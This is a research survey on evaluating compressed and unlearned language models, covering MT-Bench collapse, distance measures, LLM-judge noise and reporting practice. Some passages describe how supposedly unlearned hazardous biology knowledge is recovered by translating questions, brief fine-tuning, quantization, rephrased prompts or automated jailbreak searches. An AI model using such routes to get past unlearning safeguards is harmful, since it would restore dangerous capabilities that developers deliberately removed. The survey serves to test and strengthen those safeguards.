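LLMU got the lowest possible score on MT-Bench, so GPT-4 must have given every answer the lowest mark. Yet the model kept 60% of its above-chance MMLU score. SCRUB scored 1.43 on MT-Bench, close to the minimum, but kept 79% of its above-chance MMLU score. Ranking the three older methods by MMLU would put SSD last, although it was the only one of them that left a model able to converse.

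The LLMU model kept 89% of its above-chance score on hazardous biology, so few readers would think the unlearning had succeeded. SCRUB's scores are more misleading. It removed about half of the above-chance biology score and only a fifth of the MMLU score, which looks like a partial success. Only MT-Bench showed that the model could barely produce an acceptable answer.

Unlearning need not destroy generation. RMU lowered Zephyr's MT-Bench score by 0.23 points, and those of two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, by 0.06 and 0.13. Zephyr's average MMLU score also held steady, but its accuracy on the virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, so RMU had removed harmless virology knowledge along with the hazardous kind.

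The low scores are weaker evidence about LLMU and SCRUB in general. Li and colleagues ran LLMU for a fixed number of steps, without its usual rule of stopping once the loss on the unwanted text reaches a limit. SCRUB was designed for image classifiers and works poorly when given only a small part of the material to be removed. The final models came from a search over learning rates and other settings, so different settings might have given different scores.

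### Questions the model does not answer

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested LLMU and RMU on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using only what a user could see. When they applied LLMU to Llama with WMDP material, MMLU fell from 65.1% to 51.2% and MT-Bench from 8.07 to 5.17. The model kept 65% of its above-chance MMLU score and 59% of its MT-Bench score above the minimum of 1, so the two scores fell by similar proportions.

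Their method of choosing models probably explains why they found no collapse. They looked for checkpoints that scored below 20% on the unwanted knowledge, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. This ruled out any model with the lowest possible MT-Bench score. The Llama model scored just above the MMLU and MT-Bench cutoffs.

They also gave two accuracies for each multiple-choice test, one over all questions and one over the questions that the model really answered. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share it answered. These are the results for WMDP biology:

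| | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, answered questions | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 71.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
| Llama, LLMU | 3.0% | 59.4% | 5% |
| Llama, RMU | 10.8% | 29.6% | 36% |
| Zephyr, original | 66.3% | 66.5% | almost 100% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5% | 68.9% | 27% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6% | 39.1% | 37% |

A score of 3% can't be a sign of ignorance, because guessing would give 25%. After LLMU, Llama answered about one question in twenty and got most of those right. Zephyr was slightly more accurate than before on the questions it answered. The questions the models answered may have been easier than the rest, so these figures don't show how much the models knew overall. After RMU, the answers were much closer to guesses, which is better evidence that the model could no longer access the knowledge.

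Further tests suggest that the knowledge was still there after both methods. Translating the questions into Hindi raised the score of the LLMU version of Llama from 3.0% to 37.4%. Doshi and Stickland then fine-tuned the models on ordinary web text for 1,000 steps, and Llama's accuracy on WMDP biology rose to 72.7% after LLMU and 72.0% after RMU, both slightly above the original model's. That small amount of general text could hardly have taught the model specialised virology. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the two methods teach a model to filter out certain questions rather than remove what it knows.

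Perplexity behaved very differently from the other scores. Zephyr's perplexity on web text was 7.90 before unlearning, and it rose to about 30,000 after LLMU with WMDP material and to 2.13 billion after LLMU with Wikipedia's biology articles. RMU raised it only to 8.49 and 10.3. Zephyr's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. A perplexity in the billions means the model gives the tokens that actually come next far less probability than that.

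If that model met the selection rule, it still scored above 5 on MT-Bench. LLMU had trained on running text, so the damage may have been concentrated in that kind of text rather than in conversation. Perplexity tends to understate the harm from pruning, but here it seems to have overstated the harm to chat.

### Twelve methods on the same model

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) made the broadest comparison in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, which first appeared in October 2025. They used twelve methods to remove biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested both forgetting and retained ability in two formats.

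Five of the methods push the model's predictions on the unwanted text away from the original's. The simplest way to do this is gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on that text. The loss has no upper limit, so training can continue until the model breaks. A gentler version called NPO uses a loss that can be written as

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,E\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

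where p is the changed model's probability for the unwanted text, p₀ is the original's, and β is a setting. As p falls far below p₀, the ratio approaches zero and the loss flattens out, so the push fades. Fan and colleagues call NPO and its relatives "divergence-driven". The others in this group are GradDiff, SimNPO, NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM.

Such methods can easily harm ordinary writing. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) point out in *Learning What to Forget* that a passage about a dangerous subject also contains commas, function words and common phrases. A loss that treats every token alike makes the model less likely to use those too.

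RMU and three related methods (RR, RMU+LAT and TAR) disturb hidden states instead. The remaining three (DPO, IDK+AP and ELM) train the model to decline questions about the unwanted subject.

Fan and colleagues measured forgetting in written answers with an entailment score, the share of answers that a classifier judged to imply the reference answer. The original model scored 0.70, and a lower score is supposed to mean better forgetting. They measured retained ability with multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA) and tests that require written answers (IFEval and GSM8K).

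| Methods | Entailment score | Effect on retained written ability |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM | 0.00–0.03 | Much larger loss than in multiple choice |
| RMU, RR, RMU+LAT | 0.16–0.21 | Better preserved |
| TAR | 0.00 | Marked decline compared with RMU |
| DPO | 0.24 | Comparable to the original model |

ELM left the most knowledge in written answers, scoring 0.38. IDK+AP scored 0.07 but had the worst overall balance between forgetting and retained ability, while RMU had the best.

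Most of the methods with an entailment score near zero also damaged the model's writing. Incoherent text never implies the right answer, so it gets a perfect score for forgetting. Damage is even easier to mistake for forgetting on a written test than on multiple choice, where a broken model still gets about a quarter of the answers right by luck. Replacing WMDP's four options with open questions therefore solves the problem only if the evaluator also checks written answers on unrelated subjects.

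On one WMDP question about RNA viruses, the original model chose the correct option, B, while the NPO and RMU versions both chose D. A multiple-choice test would have scored the two versions the same, but their written answers differed. The NPO version repeated "@nate" over and over, and the RMU version produced "it is not the way it is added by someone". Neither answer makes sense, but RMU's consists of English words.

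Fan and colleagues then compared the logits of the four answer letters with those of each model's most likely tokens. After NPO, the four letters had similarly low logits, while the tokens of the malformed output had much higher ones. After RMU, the logits stayed closer to the original model's, but the order of the letters changed. In pruned models, the letters often kept their order even when they ranked far below the top tokens.

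A multiple-choice score can't distinguish forgetting from collapse. In an invented example, a model that has forgotten an answer gives the letters A to D logits of 20.0, 20.0, 20.0 and 20.1, and gives much lower logits to all other tokens. A broken model gives the letters 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and gives a nonsense token 25. Log-likelihood scoring picks D for both models. But when generating an answer, the first model would write "D", while the broken one would write nonsense because the four letters together have less than a billionth of the probability.

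Fan and colleagues describe NPO's retained multiple-choice ability as comparable to that of the methods that disturb hidden states. But in their test of quantized models, the full-precision NPO version scored 46% on MMLU and the RMU version 60%, while their WMDP scores were almost equal at 28% and 27%. The MMLU scores are 21 and 35 points above the 25% expected by chance. These scores show that NPO did more damage than RMU, but not that the NPO model's written answers had broken down.

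### When broken output looks like security

Researchers also test whether an attacker can get the removed knowledge back. A model that has trouble writing coherent text is more likely to pass this test, because it also has trouble writing a dangerous answer. Fan and colleagues found that the basic divergence-driven methods generally resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model reveal what it should withhold) better than the methods that disturb hidden states. They suggest that the damaged models were less sensitive to attack because they had lost some of their ability to generate text.

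Li and colleagues tested the unlearning method RMU with an algorithm that searches for a string of text to make a model comply, using one biology and one cybersecurity prompt. The original Yi-34B complied within 50 steps, while the RMU version still wrote gibberish after 2,500. They took this as a sign of resilience. The RMU version scored 7.59 on MT-Bench, so it had not collapsed in general, and the nonsense was probably confined to dangerous subjects. But this nonsense doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. When they fine-tuned an RMU version of Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity texts, its cybersecurity score recovered.

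*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of a model giving nonsense answers while still having the knowledge. The researchers tried to remove 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and counted a fact as known if any of many rephrased questions brought it out. Direct questions brought out 92% of the facts before unlearning, but only one fact (4%) after RMU. When the researchers added questions that didn't name the disaster, the figure rose to 80%. With questions that stated the fact and asked for the event, it was 100%.

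The same model failed a harmless spelling question about the word "Challenger". When asked which letter is the first to appear a second time, the original model answered "L", while the RMU version wrote "in the Answer Answer Answer". RMU had trained the model to produce broken text when the name appeared, but had not removed the facts.

Further compression can also create a false impression of forgetting. Fan and colleagues quantized models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books and asked them questions. With 4-bit weights, the RMU version's score on the removed material fell from 24.4 to 8.2, which looks like better unlearning, but its score on the material it was meant to keep also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8. The NPO version's score on the removed material instead rose from 2.1 to 30.3, which means much of the knowledge that seemed to be gone was still recoverable.

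### Checks on generated text

Unlearning papers now often include tests meant to catch broken output. The simplest test is to read the answers. Peleg and colleagues read answers to questions about removed facts and found that methods that only suppress an answer do not control what replaces it. Some models wrote gibberish, and others invented harmful claims about a living person. Models trained with JensUn to say "No idea" sometimes began that refusal and then continued with irrelevant text. All of these outputs would pass a test that checks only whether the right answer is missing.

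Repetition is easy to measure automatically. Peleg and colleagues had each model answer 500 general requests and calculated the entropy of its two- and three-word sequences:

$$H=-\sum_k f_k\log_2 f_k$$

where f_k is the share of all sequences that are sequence k. Text that alternates between two words has only two different pairs, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, while 256 different pairs give 8 bits. Low entropy therefore reveals loops. It doesn't reveal every kind of nonsense, because a random string of symbols has high entropy. The digits and symbols that Qwen produced after losing eight attention layers might well have passed.

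A win rate can detect more kinds of damage. An LLM judge compares answers from the changed and original models to the same requests, and a rate of 50% means the judge rates them equally good. Peleg and colleagues used 100 requests, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a rate of 46% could easily be due to chance.

Yüce and colleagues report MMLU, repetition and win rate side by side. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TOFU, a benchmark in which models must forget invented authors. Forget quality is the percentage reduction in how much of the removed answers a judge could still find, even after rephrasing. A lower repetition score means more repetitive text.

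| | Forget quality | MMLU | Repetition score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 66.6 | 546 | 50.0 |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 65.3 | 236 | 11.0 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 65.3 | 540 | 50.5 |
| DPO | 59.5 | 64.3 | 533 | 38.5 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 66.2 | 551 | 48.5 |

JensUn and RMU have the same MMLU score, 1.3 points below the original model's. The judge found RMU's answers as good as the original's, but preferred JensUn's only 11% of the time. JensUn also had the best forget quality of the methods compared, so anyone who looked only at forgetting and MMLU would have chosen it, even though it had nearly lost the ability to write.

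These results also support only limited conclusions about whole families of methods. NPO broke Llama's writing in Fan and colleagues' experiment but left it almost unharmed in this one, while DPO did worse in this experiment than in theirs. The two groups used different training data and settings. NPO also removed much less in this experiment, with a forget quality of only 48%, so it may have changed the model less. When Yüce and colleagues used JensUn to remove facts about real people from Phi-3-mini, the model had a normal repetition score and a win rate of 46.5%.

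The Phi-3-mini experiment also shows why measuring repetition can't replace measuring a win rate. After NPO, the model's text was slightly less repetitive than the original's, and its MMLU score had fallen only from 70.1% to 68.1%, but its win rate was 33.5%.

A judge can also grade fluency separately from content. In *ICU-Bench* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge gave written answers 0 if they were unreadable, 1 if understandable but unnatural, and 2 if fluent, whether or not they were correct. The models read images as well as text, and had to forget people from synthetic medical reports and labour contracts in 100 successive requests.

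Wang and colleagues graded answers about forgotten and retained people separately, which helps show where the damage is. After 100 requests, a method called KL-Min scored 0.37 on forgotten people and 1.84 on retained ones, so its nonsense was mostly confined to the people it was meant to forget. Another method, MANU, scored 0.45 on both. On multiple-choice questions about document images, MANU reduced accuracy on forgotten people from 89.1% to 21.8% in one model and from 65.8% to 24.2% in the other. But accuracy on retained people also fell, to 25.2% and 23.8%, so the low scores on forgotten people don't show selective forgetting.

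## What to report beside multiple-choice accuracy

Besides multiple-choice accuracy, evaluators can report how far the changed model's probabilities have moved from the original's, or they can test its written answers. Measuring the distance needs no answer key and picks up changes too small to affect accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a change did any harm. Testing written answers does show that, but it takes more computing and often depends on a judge that makes mistakes.

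### Distance from the original model

Suppose both models read the same text of T tokens. Let p_t(v) be the original model's probability for token v at position t, and q_t(v) the changed model's. The three usual measures are averages over the positions:

$$\text{KL}=\frac1T\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\,\bigl[\log p_t(v)-\log q_t(v)\bigr]$$

$$\text{TV}=\frac1T\sum_t\frac12\sum_v\lvert p_t(v)-q_t(v)\rvert$$

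$$\text{token flip rate}=\frac1T\sum_t\mathbf 1\bigl[\arg\max p_t\neq\arg\max q_t\bigr]$$

KL divergence has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if the changed model gives zero probability to a token to which the original gave nonzero probability. Total variation (TV) runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. If both models sample, TV is also the smallest possible chance that they draw different tokens. The token flip rate is the share of positions where greedy decoding would pick a different token.

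In this invented example, the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| | "cold" | "light" | "dense" | KL (nats) | TV | Token flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, original | 50% | 40% | 10% | | | |
| Position 1, changed | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.022 | 0.10 | yes |
| Position 2, original | 80% | 15% | 5% | | | |
| Position 2, changed | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.092 | 0.20 | no |

The probabilities moved twice as far at the second position, but the token changed only at the first, because its margin was narrow. So neither distance determines whether the token changes at a single position, though total variation is a good predictor of the number of changes over a long text.

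Almeida Felicio showed this with the same 802 altered copies used to link token flips to KL divergence. The alterations included quantization, weight pruning, layer removal and random noise. In most tests, the original model wrote answers by greedy decoding, then the original and the altered copy each assigned probabilities to that text. The ratio of token flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A total variation of 0.10 therefore means roughly one token in ten changes, whatever the model or alteration.

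KL divergence has no such fixed conversion, because it averages squared effects. Suppose an alteration causes a divergence of 0.01 nats at every position of one text, and 0.1 nats at a tenth of the positions of another, with none elsewhere. Both texts average 0.01 nats. But token flips scale with the square root of the divergence at each position, and the square roots average 0.1 on the first text and 0.03 on the second, so we expect about three times as many flips on the first. Ordinary prose resembles the first text, and arithmetic solutions resemble the second because most of their tokens are nearly certain.

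This matters when comparing numbers from different papers. Almeida Felicio compared all pairs of altered copies whose token flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with the higher flip rate had the smaller distance.

| What the two copies have in common | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by TV |
|---|---|---|
| Same original model and same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same original model, different text | 8.1% | 0.7% |
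| Any two copies, across models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence is therefore adequate for ranking several versions of one model on one text, but total variation is the better number to publish. An evaluator who can run both models can count the token flips directly, with no extra computing. Flips and total variation have been nearly equal in tests, but this may not always hold. In a later test on program code, for which Almeida Felicio had registered the criteria in advance, the median ratio of the two was 0.91 for one new model, Mistral-Nemo.

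Total variation can be large even when accuracy hardly changes. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) quantized the 7-billion-parameter model Teuken to 4 bits and tested it on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7%, and 4.84% of the answers flipped, but the total variation was 0.56. They measured total variation only at the first token after the prompt, so it doesn't describe a whole written answer.

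Qamar and colleagues also prove that sorting the vocabulary into answer categories can't increase the total variation distance. If the categories are the four answer letters and "other" for every remaining token, the distance over these five categories can be small even when the distance over the full vocabulary is large.

The proof doesn't cover log-likelihood scoring, which ignores the other tokens and compares only the letters. Suppose A and B have probabilities of 0.06% and 0.04%, and the alteration swaps them. The total variation over the vocabulary is only 0.0002, but the model's answer changes from A to B. A small total variation therefore can't replace a multiple-choice test either.

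Errors in computing these distances are largest for the mildest alterations. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that PyTorch's standard KL routine, run with 16-bit numbers, gave anything from 0 to 58% of the true divergence for an 8-bit copy, depending on how many rows of data each call processed. Results computed directly from the logits varied by less than 0.5%. Low precision also creates exact ties between the top two tokens, at about 1% of steps in a typical case in Almeida Felicio's data, and which token ranks first then depends on rounding.

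### Distance has no direction

A compressed model should imitate the original, so any distance between them is a fault, but users care more about whether the answers got worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether KL divergence from the original predicts worse answers. The study covered 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, and compared each version's divergence on Wikipedia text with its average score on tests that included programming, arithmetic and tool use.

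| Rank correlation between KL and average score | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All versions | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Versions close to the original | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| More heavily damaged versions | −0.80 | −0.94 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher divergence always went with a lower score. The divergence separated good versions from bad ones but couldn't rank the good ones, which a developer would choose between. Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of the "close" group at a point below which the correlation was no longer significant, so that choice partly explains why the correlation disappears there. Thirteen other measures of distance, including perplexity and the share of unchanged top tokens, gave the same result.

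They explain it by separating the number of test results that change from the share of those changes that are improvements. In the group of Qwen versions close to the original, KL divergence correlated at 0.94 with the number of changes, but its relation to the share of improvements was weak and depended on the task.

The direction of the change can matter a great deal, as with the two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that had the same divergence but scored about 38 points apart on GSM8K. A very small divergence is more reassuring. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasingly strong noise to models and found that accuracy held up as long as the divergence stayed below 0.01 nats, including on tests of written mathematics and programming. But noise affects the whole model, and an alteration that concentrates its damage in a few important tokens might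 do more harm at the same average divergence.

Evaluators can test statistically whether answer flips lean towards wrong answers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed and checks whether more of them went from right to wrong than chance would explain. Suppose that on 14,000 questions, 520 right answers became wrong and 440 wrong ones became right, so accuracy fell by 0.6 points. If the two scores are treated as coming from separate exams, they differ by only about one standard error, which could easily be chance. Under McNemar's test, the difference is 80/√960, or 2.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a lean that strong towards wrong answers about once in 200 tries.

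The same paper includes the objection that answers often flip even without compression. An evaluator should therefore run the original model twice and report how many answers flip between runs.

All these distances rely on teacher forcing, so like perplexity they can't show whether errors compound. One way to test that is to let the changed model write and then measure the original model's perplexity on its text. Rasymas and Kvedaras checked how well this "cross-perplexity" ranked the original, pruned and merged versions of a model by quality on their five web-hosting tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, it scored 0.70. The share of answers stuck in loops scored 0.74, and the variety of word pairs scored 0.15 once they had set the loops aside. Cross-perplexity needs a separate count of loops, because repeated text becomes easy to predict and may get a good score.

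### Tests of written answers

Tasks with exact answers are the simplest written tests, and they can expose damage that barely lowers multiple-choice accuracy. *What We Keep of What We Forget* replaced a quarter of the experts in each of three mixture-of-experts models with those experts' average outputs. The models kept 92% to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy, uncorrected for guessing, but only 5% to 65% of their GSM8K scores and 0% to 17% of their programming scores.

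The way a script marks the answers affects what such a test detects. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked GSM8K answers from more than 35 model versions in two ways. Strict marking accepts only the number after a set marker, while flexible marking searches the whole answer for numbers. A model that fails only under strict marking can probably still do the arithmetic but no longer follows the format. Flexible marking can pick up an irrelevant number that the model wrote after the solution. Reporting both scores shows readers how much the result depends on the marking method.

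Ning and colleagues also used IFEval, in which one prompt can contain several instructions. Compressed models usually kept more of their score on single instructions than on whole prompts, which count as correct only if every instruction is followed. Ning and colleagues conclude that compressed models lose the ability to coordinate instructions before they lose the ability to recognize each one. The same pattern could also arise if a model became less likely to follow each instruction, with no separate loss of coordination. If the chance of following one instruction falls from 95% to 85%, the model keeps 89% of its score on single instructions. The chance of following three independent instructions falls from 86% to 61%, so the model keeps only 72% of its score on prompts with three instructions. The whole-prompt score is still worth reporting because users want every instruction followed.

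Scores based on similarity to a reference answer are more likely to mislead. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, pruned models lost much of their ability to select the true option, but their written answers scored relatively high when a program compared them with reference answers. Ning and colleagues warn against treating those high scores as evidence of truthfulness.

### What production tasks reveal

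Rasymas and Kvedaras tested for failures that stop a product from working. They gave each model 2,000 real requests for marketing emails and required it to return each email as HTML inside JSON, a data format that software can read only if the syntax is correct. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B and the versions with half their experts removed.

| | Original | Pruned by half | Merged by half |
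|---|---|---|---|
| Emails that met every format rule | 88.7% | 59.2% | 34.4% |
| Average score of those emails, out of 100 | 79.2 | 76.5 | 73.1 |
| Emails too wide for a phone screen | 10.0% | 35.1% | 51.7% |
| Emails that ran to the length limit | 6 of 2,000 | 102 of 2,000 | 215 of 2,000 |

Invalid JSON also rose, from 1.1% of the original model's answers to 12.2% of the merged model's. Wherever an email score fell significantly, broken rules accounted for about 90% or more of the loss. A judge who read only the emails that displayed properly would have found little wrong. The runaway answers also cost money, because the merged model produced about 11.4 million tokens for the same 2,000 requests, twice as many as the original.

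Averages hid other losses. After pruning removed a quarter of the experts, the share of products that the model put in an acceptable shop category fell by only one point. But 4.8% of the answers had become wrong and 3.8% had become right, and a shop that switched models would find 22% of its products in a different category. The overall pass rate for short advertising texts hid a gap between languages. The version with a quarter of its experts merged away passed 97.7% of the time in English and 55.1% in other languages.

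Strict format rules can mislead in the other direction, by making a pruned model look better than the original. The original Qwen3-30B often left out the outer HTML tag, an omission that scores zero under the company's rules, so it averaged only 26.1. The version with a quarter of its experts pruned averaged 51.3. When Rasymas and Kvedaras relaxed two rules, the original scored 70.2 and the pruned version 71.1. Pruning had made the model include the tag more often, which raised its score under the strict rules. Reporting each rule separately prevents this mistake.

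Software can also force a model to produce valid JSON by blocking any token that would break the syntax. Rasymas and Kvedaras did this for two tasks, as the company does, and at least 99.9% of those answers were valid. An evaluator should test with this blocking if the product will use it, and without it to measure what the model can still do on its own.

### How noisy the judge is

Advice, stories and explanations can't be scored by matching an exact answer, so evaluators rely on LLM judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models mark the same answers 50 times each on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated marks for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a single mark could be off by about 1.2 points either way.

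The average of many marks is much steadier than a single mark. MT-Bench has 160 marks, and if their errors are independent, the average varies by about 0.09 points either way. A drop of 0.6 points after quantization is too large to be random judging noise, though it could still depend on the choice of questions or judge.

Judges' pairwise verdicts are less stable when the answers are close in quality. Yagubyan's judges went against their own majority verdict in 13.6% of comparisons, and it took 11 repeats on average to recover the majority verdict 95% of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the rate of contrary verdicts to 2.8% for one judge but only to 7.9% for the other. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three open-weight models choose between pairs of MT-Bench conversations. The most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

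Yagubyan used only 29 tasks and deliberately paired good answers, which scored above 9 out of 10 on average. A judge that is inconsistent on such pairs may still reliably tell a good answer from a string of digits. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, supports this. Across ten runs of its judge, the noise was small compared with the spread between strong and weak models, but about as large as the gap between neighbours in the ranking. Judge noise is therefore a serious problem for comparing two quantized models but a minor one for detecting a collapse.

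Repeating the judgment doesn't remove a judge's bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that judges of school essays were consistently too harsh or too lenient, each in its own way, so repeating the judgment made the score more precise but didn't correct it. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) likewise measures a judge's consistency separately from its agreement with people. If a judge is equally harsh on the original and the changed model, the bias cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

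A judge's bias towards long answers doesn't cancel out when comparing a model before and after an alteration, because the alteration often changes the length of the answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on answers that had been padded without being improved and on answers that had been cut short. Three clearly preferred the padded versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. All five could recognise that complete answers were better than truncated ones. An altered model that rambles may therefore lose too few marks with one judge and too many with another, and readers need to see the answer lengths beside the marks to notice this.

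The rating scale also matters. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that on a scale from 1 to 10, judges nearly always gave preferred answers high scores, often above 8, and gave rejected answers only slightly lower ones. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen judges scored most mathematical solutions near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found that scores depend on the range of numbers offered to the judge. With one unusual range, the share of answers given the maximum score was 14.3% when the judging was in Chinese and 38.7% when it was in Japanese. An evaluator therefore has to use the same judge, prompt, scale and language for both models.

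### What a floor score can mean

A mark of 1 means the judge gave the answer no credit, but it doesn't show why. Looping text, random symbols, an answer in the wrong language, an empty reply and fluent text on the wrong subject can all get this mark. A fault in the test can also cause it, such as a missing chat template or a length limit that cuts off every answer.

The marking program can also assign the lowest score when the judge hasn't given one. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tested judges on summaries, followed an earlier convention and recorded the lowest score whenever its program couldn't find a score in the judge's reply. A long string of nonsense might well confuse a judge into replying in the wrong form. Evaluators should count replies with no readable score separately.

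A floor also hides differences below it. Of two models that both average 1.0, one might recover after brief retraining and the other might not. An average in the middle of the scale is ambiguous too. A model averages 5 if every answer earns a 5, but also if half earn 9 and half earn 1. Only the distribution of marks distinguishes these two cases. A user would find the first model mediocre, but would find that the second works well until it suddenly breaks.

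### The case for multiple choice

Multiple-choice accuracy is still worth reporting. It needs no judge or random sampling, and a question can be scored with one run of the model. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so it can detect a loss of half a point, which would be too small to distinguish from noise on a test of 164 programs. Multiple choice also finds damage that free-form tests may miss. For example, the pruned Kimi-K2 could still repair software after it had lost most of its measured exam knowledge.

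Dutta and colleagues, who argue for measuring distance, concede that accuracy may be enough when the model's actual work closely resembles the test. Results on the web-hosting tasks fit this. With half its experts pruned, Qwen3-30B kept 99% of its original score on the three tasks with short, closed answers and 70% on the two writing tasks. A company that needed only the short-answer tasks could therefore use the smaller model.

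Evaluators can also count answer flips on a multiple-choice test they already run, which only requires saving the result of each question. Dutta and colleagues found that in the larger models they tested, the rate of flips on MMLU tracked the drop in MT-Bench score well. They describe flips as a warning that may or may not be followed by worse answers for users.

Multiple-choice scores are repeatable only while the format stays fixed. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, compared 11 models on MMLU and found that small format changes, such as replacing the option letters or scoring whole answers, moved models by up to eight places in the ranking. Just shuffling the options in three subjects dropped Yi-6B from third place to ninth. An original model and its altered version should therefore be tested with identical prompts and the same scoring method, and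 a small difference between them is more convincing if it remains after the options are reshuffled.

### A report for one changed model

The table below is a report on an invented chat model with 8 billion parameters, before and after layer removal.

| Measurement | Original | Changed | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 | 0.53 | 0.48 | Lost knowledge that lucky guesses would hide |
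| MMLU answers that went from right to wrong, and from wrong to right | 0.2% and 0.2% (second run) | 9% and 5% | Changes that cancel out in the average |
| Total variation on the original model's replies | 0 | 0.12 | Shifts in tokens that aren't answer options |
| Total variation on the changed model's replies | 0 | 0.35 | Errors that build up in the model's own text |
| MT-Bench, first turn: average, and marks of 1 | 7.6, 0 of 80 | 4.6, 36 of 80 | Collapse on some requests |
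| MT-Bench, second turn: average, and marks of 1 | 7.0, 1 of 80 | 2.8, 56 of 80 | Damage that worsens during a conversation |
| Replies that reached the limit of 2,048 tokens | 1 of 160 | 70 of 160 | Loops and rambling |
| GSM8K, strict and flexible marking | 80% and 82% | 22% and 31% | Lost arithmetic, as opposed to a lost answer format |
| HumanEval | 60% | 5% | Broken syntax and faulty programs |
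| Valid JSON on request | 99% | 81% | Output that other software can't read |

The first row alone would suggest a successful compression, because the model kept 90% of its above-chance accuracy. The flips show that 14% of the results changed. The total variation of 0.12 implies that about one token in eight would differ even in a context that the original model wrote. It nearly triples in the changed model's own replies, as it would if bad tokens led to worse ones. (This measure can also fall when a model gets stuck, because both models may agree on how a loop continues.)

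The distribution of marks shows, as the averages can't, that the changed model either answers normally or breaks down. Without the marks of 1, its average was 7.5 on the first turn and 7.0 on the second, almost the same as the original model's. The judge gave 92 replies the lowest mark, but only 70 replies reached the length limit, so at least 22 of the failures must have a cause other than endless text.

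On GSM8K, flexible marking recovers nine points that the model lost by omitting the answer marker. The model still scores 51 points below the original, so the loss is mostly in the solutions themselves. If the evaluator also wants to know whether the model still retains the answers, the same questions can be asked in both multiple-choice and written form. For a model that has unlearned something, the report needs results from each written test on both the removed subject and unrelated ones, and the distances are informative only on the unrelated text.

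Below the table, the evaluator should list the settings that could produce these numbers without any damage to the model:

- the decoding method, temperature, top-p, length limit, chat template and any penalty on repetition
- the judge's exact version, prompt and scale, and the number of its replies that the program couldn't read
- the seeds for sampled answers, with the spread of scores across them
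- the method of alteration and its calibration text, and whether the evaluator repeated the alteration with another sample of that text

The last item is easy to overlook. Rasymas and Kvedaras compressed each model only once, so their error margins include variation from the choice of requests but not from the choice of calibration sample.

Finally, the report should include some complete replies from both models to the same prompts. The evaluator should choose most of them at random, since a hand-picked sample can make any model look good or broken, and add a few of the lowest-scoring ones. Ten replies take a few minutes to read and are enough to show whether the low scores come from repetitive loops, foreign words, refusals or a missing stop token.
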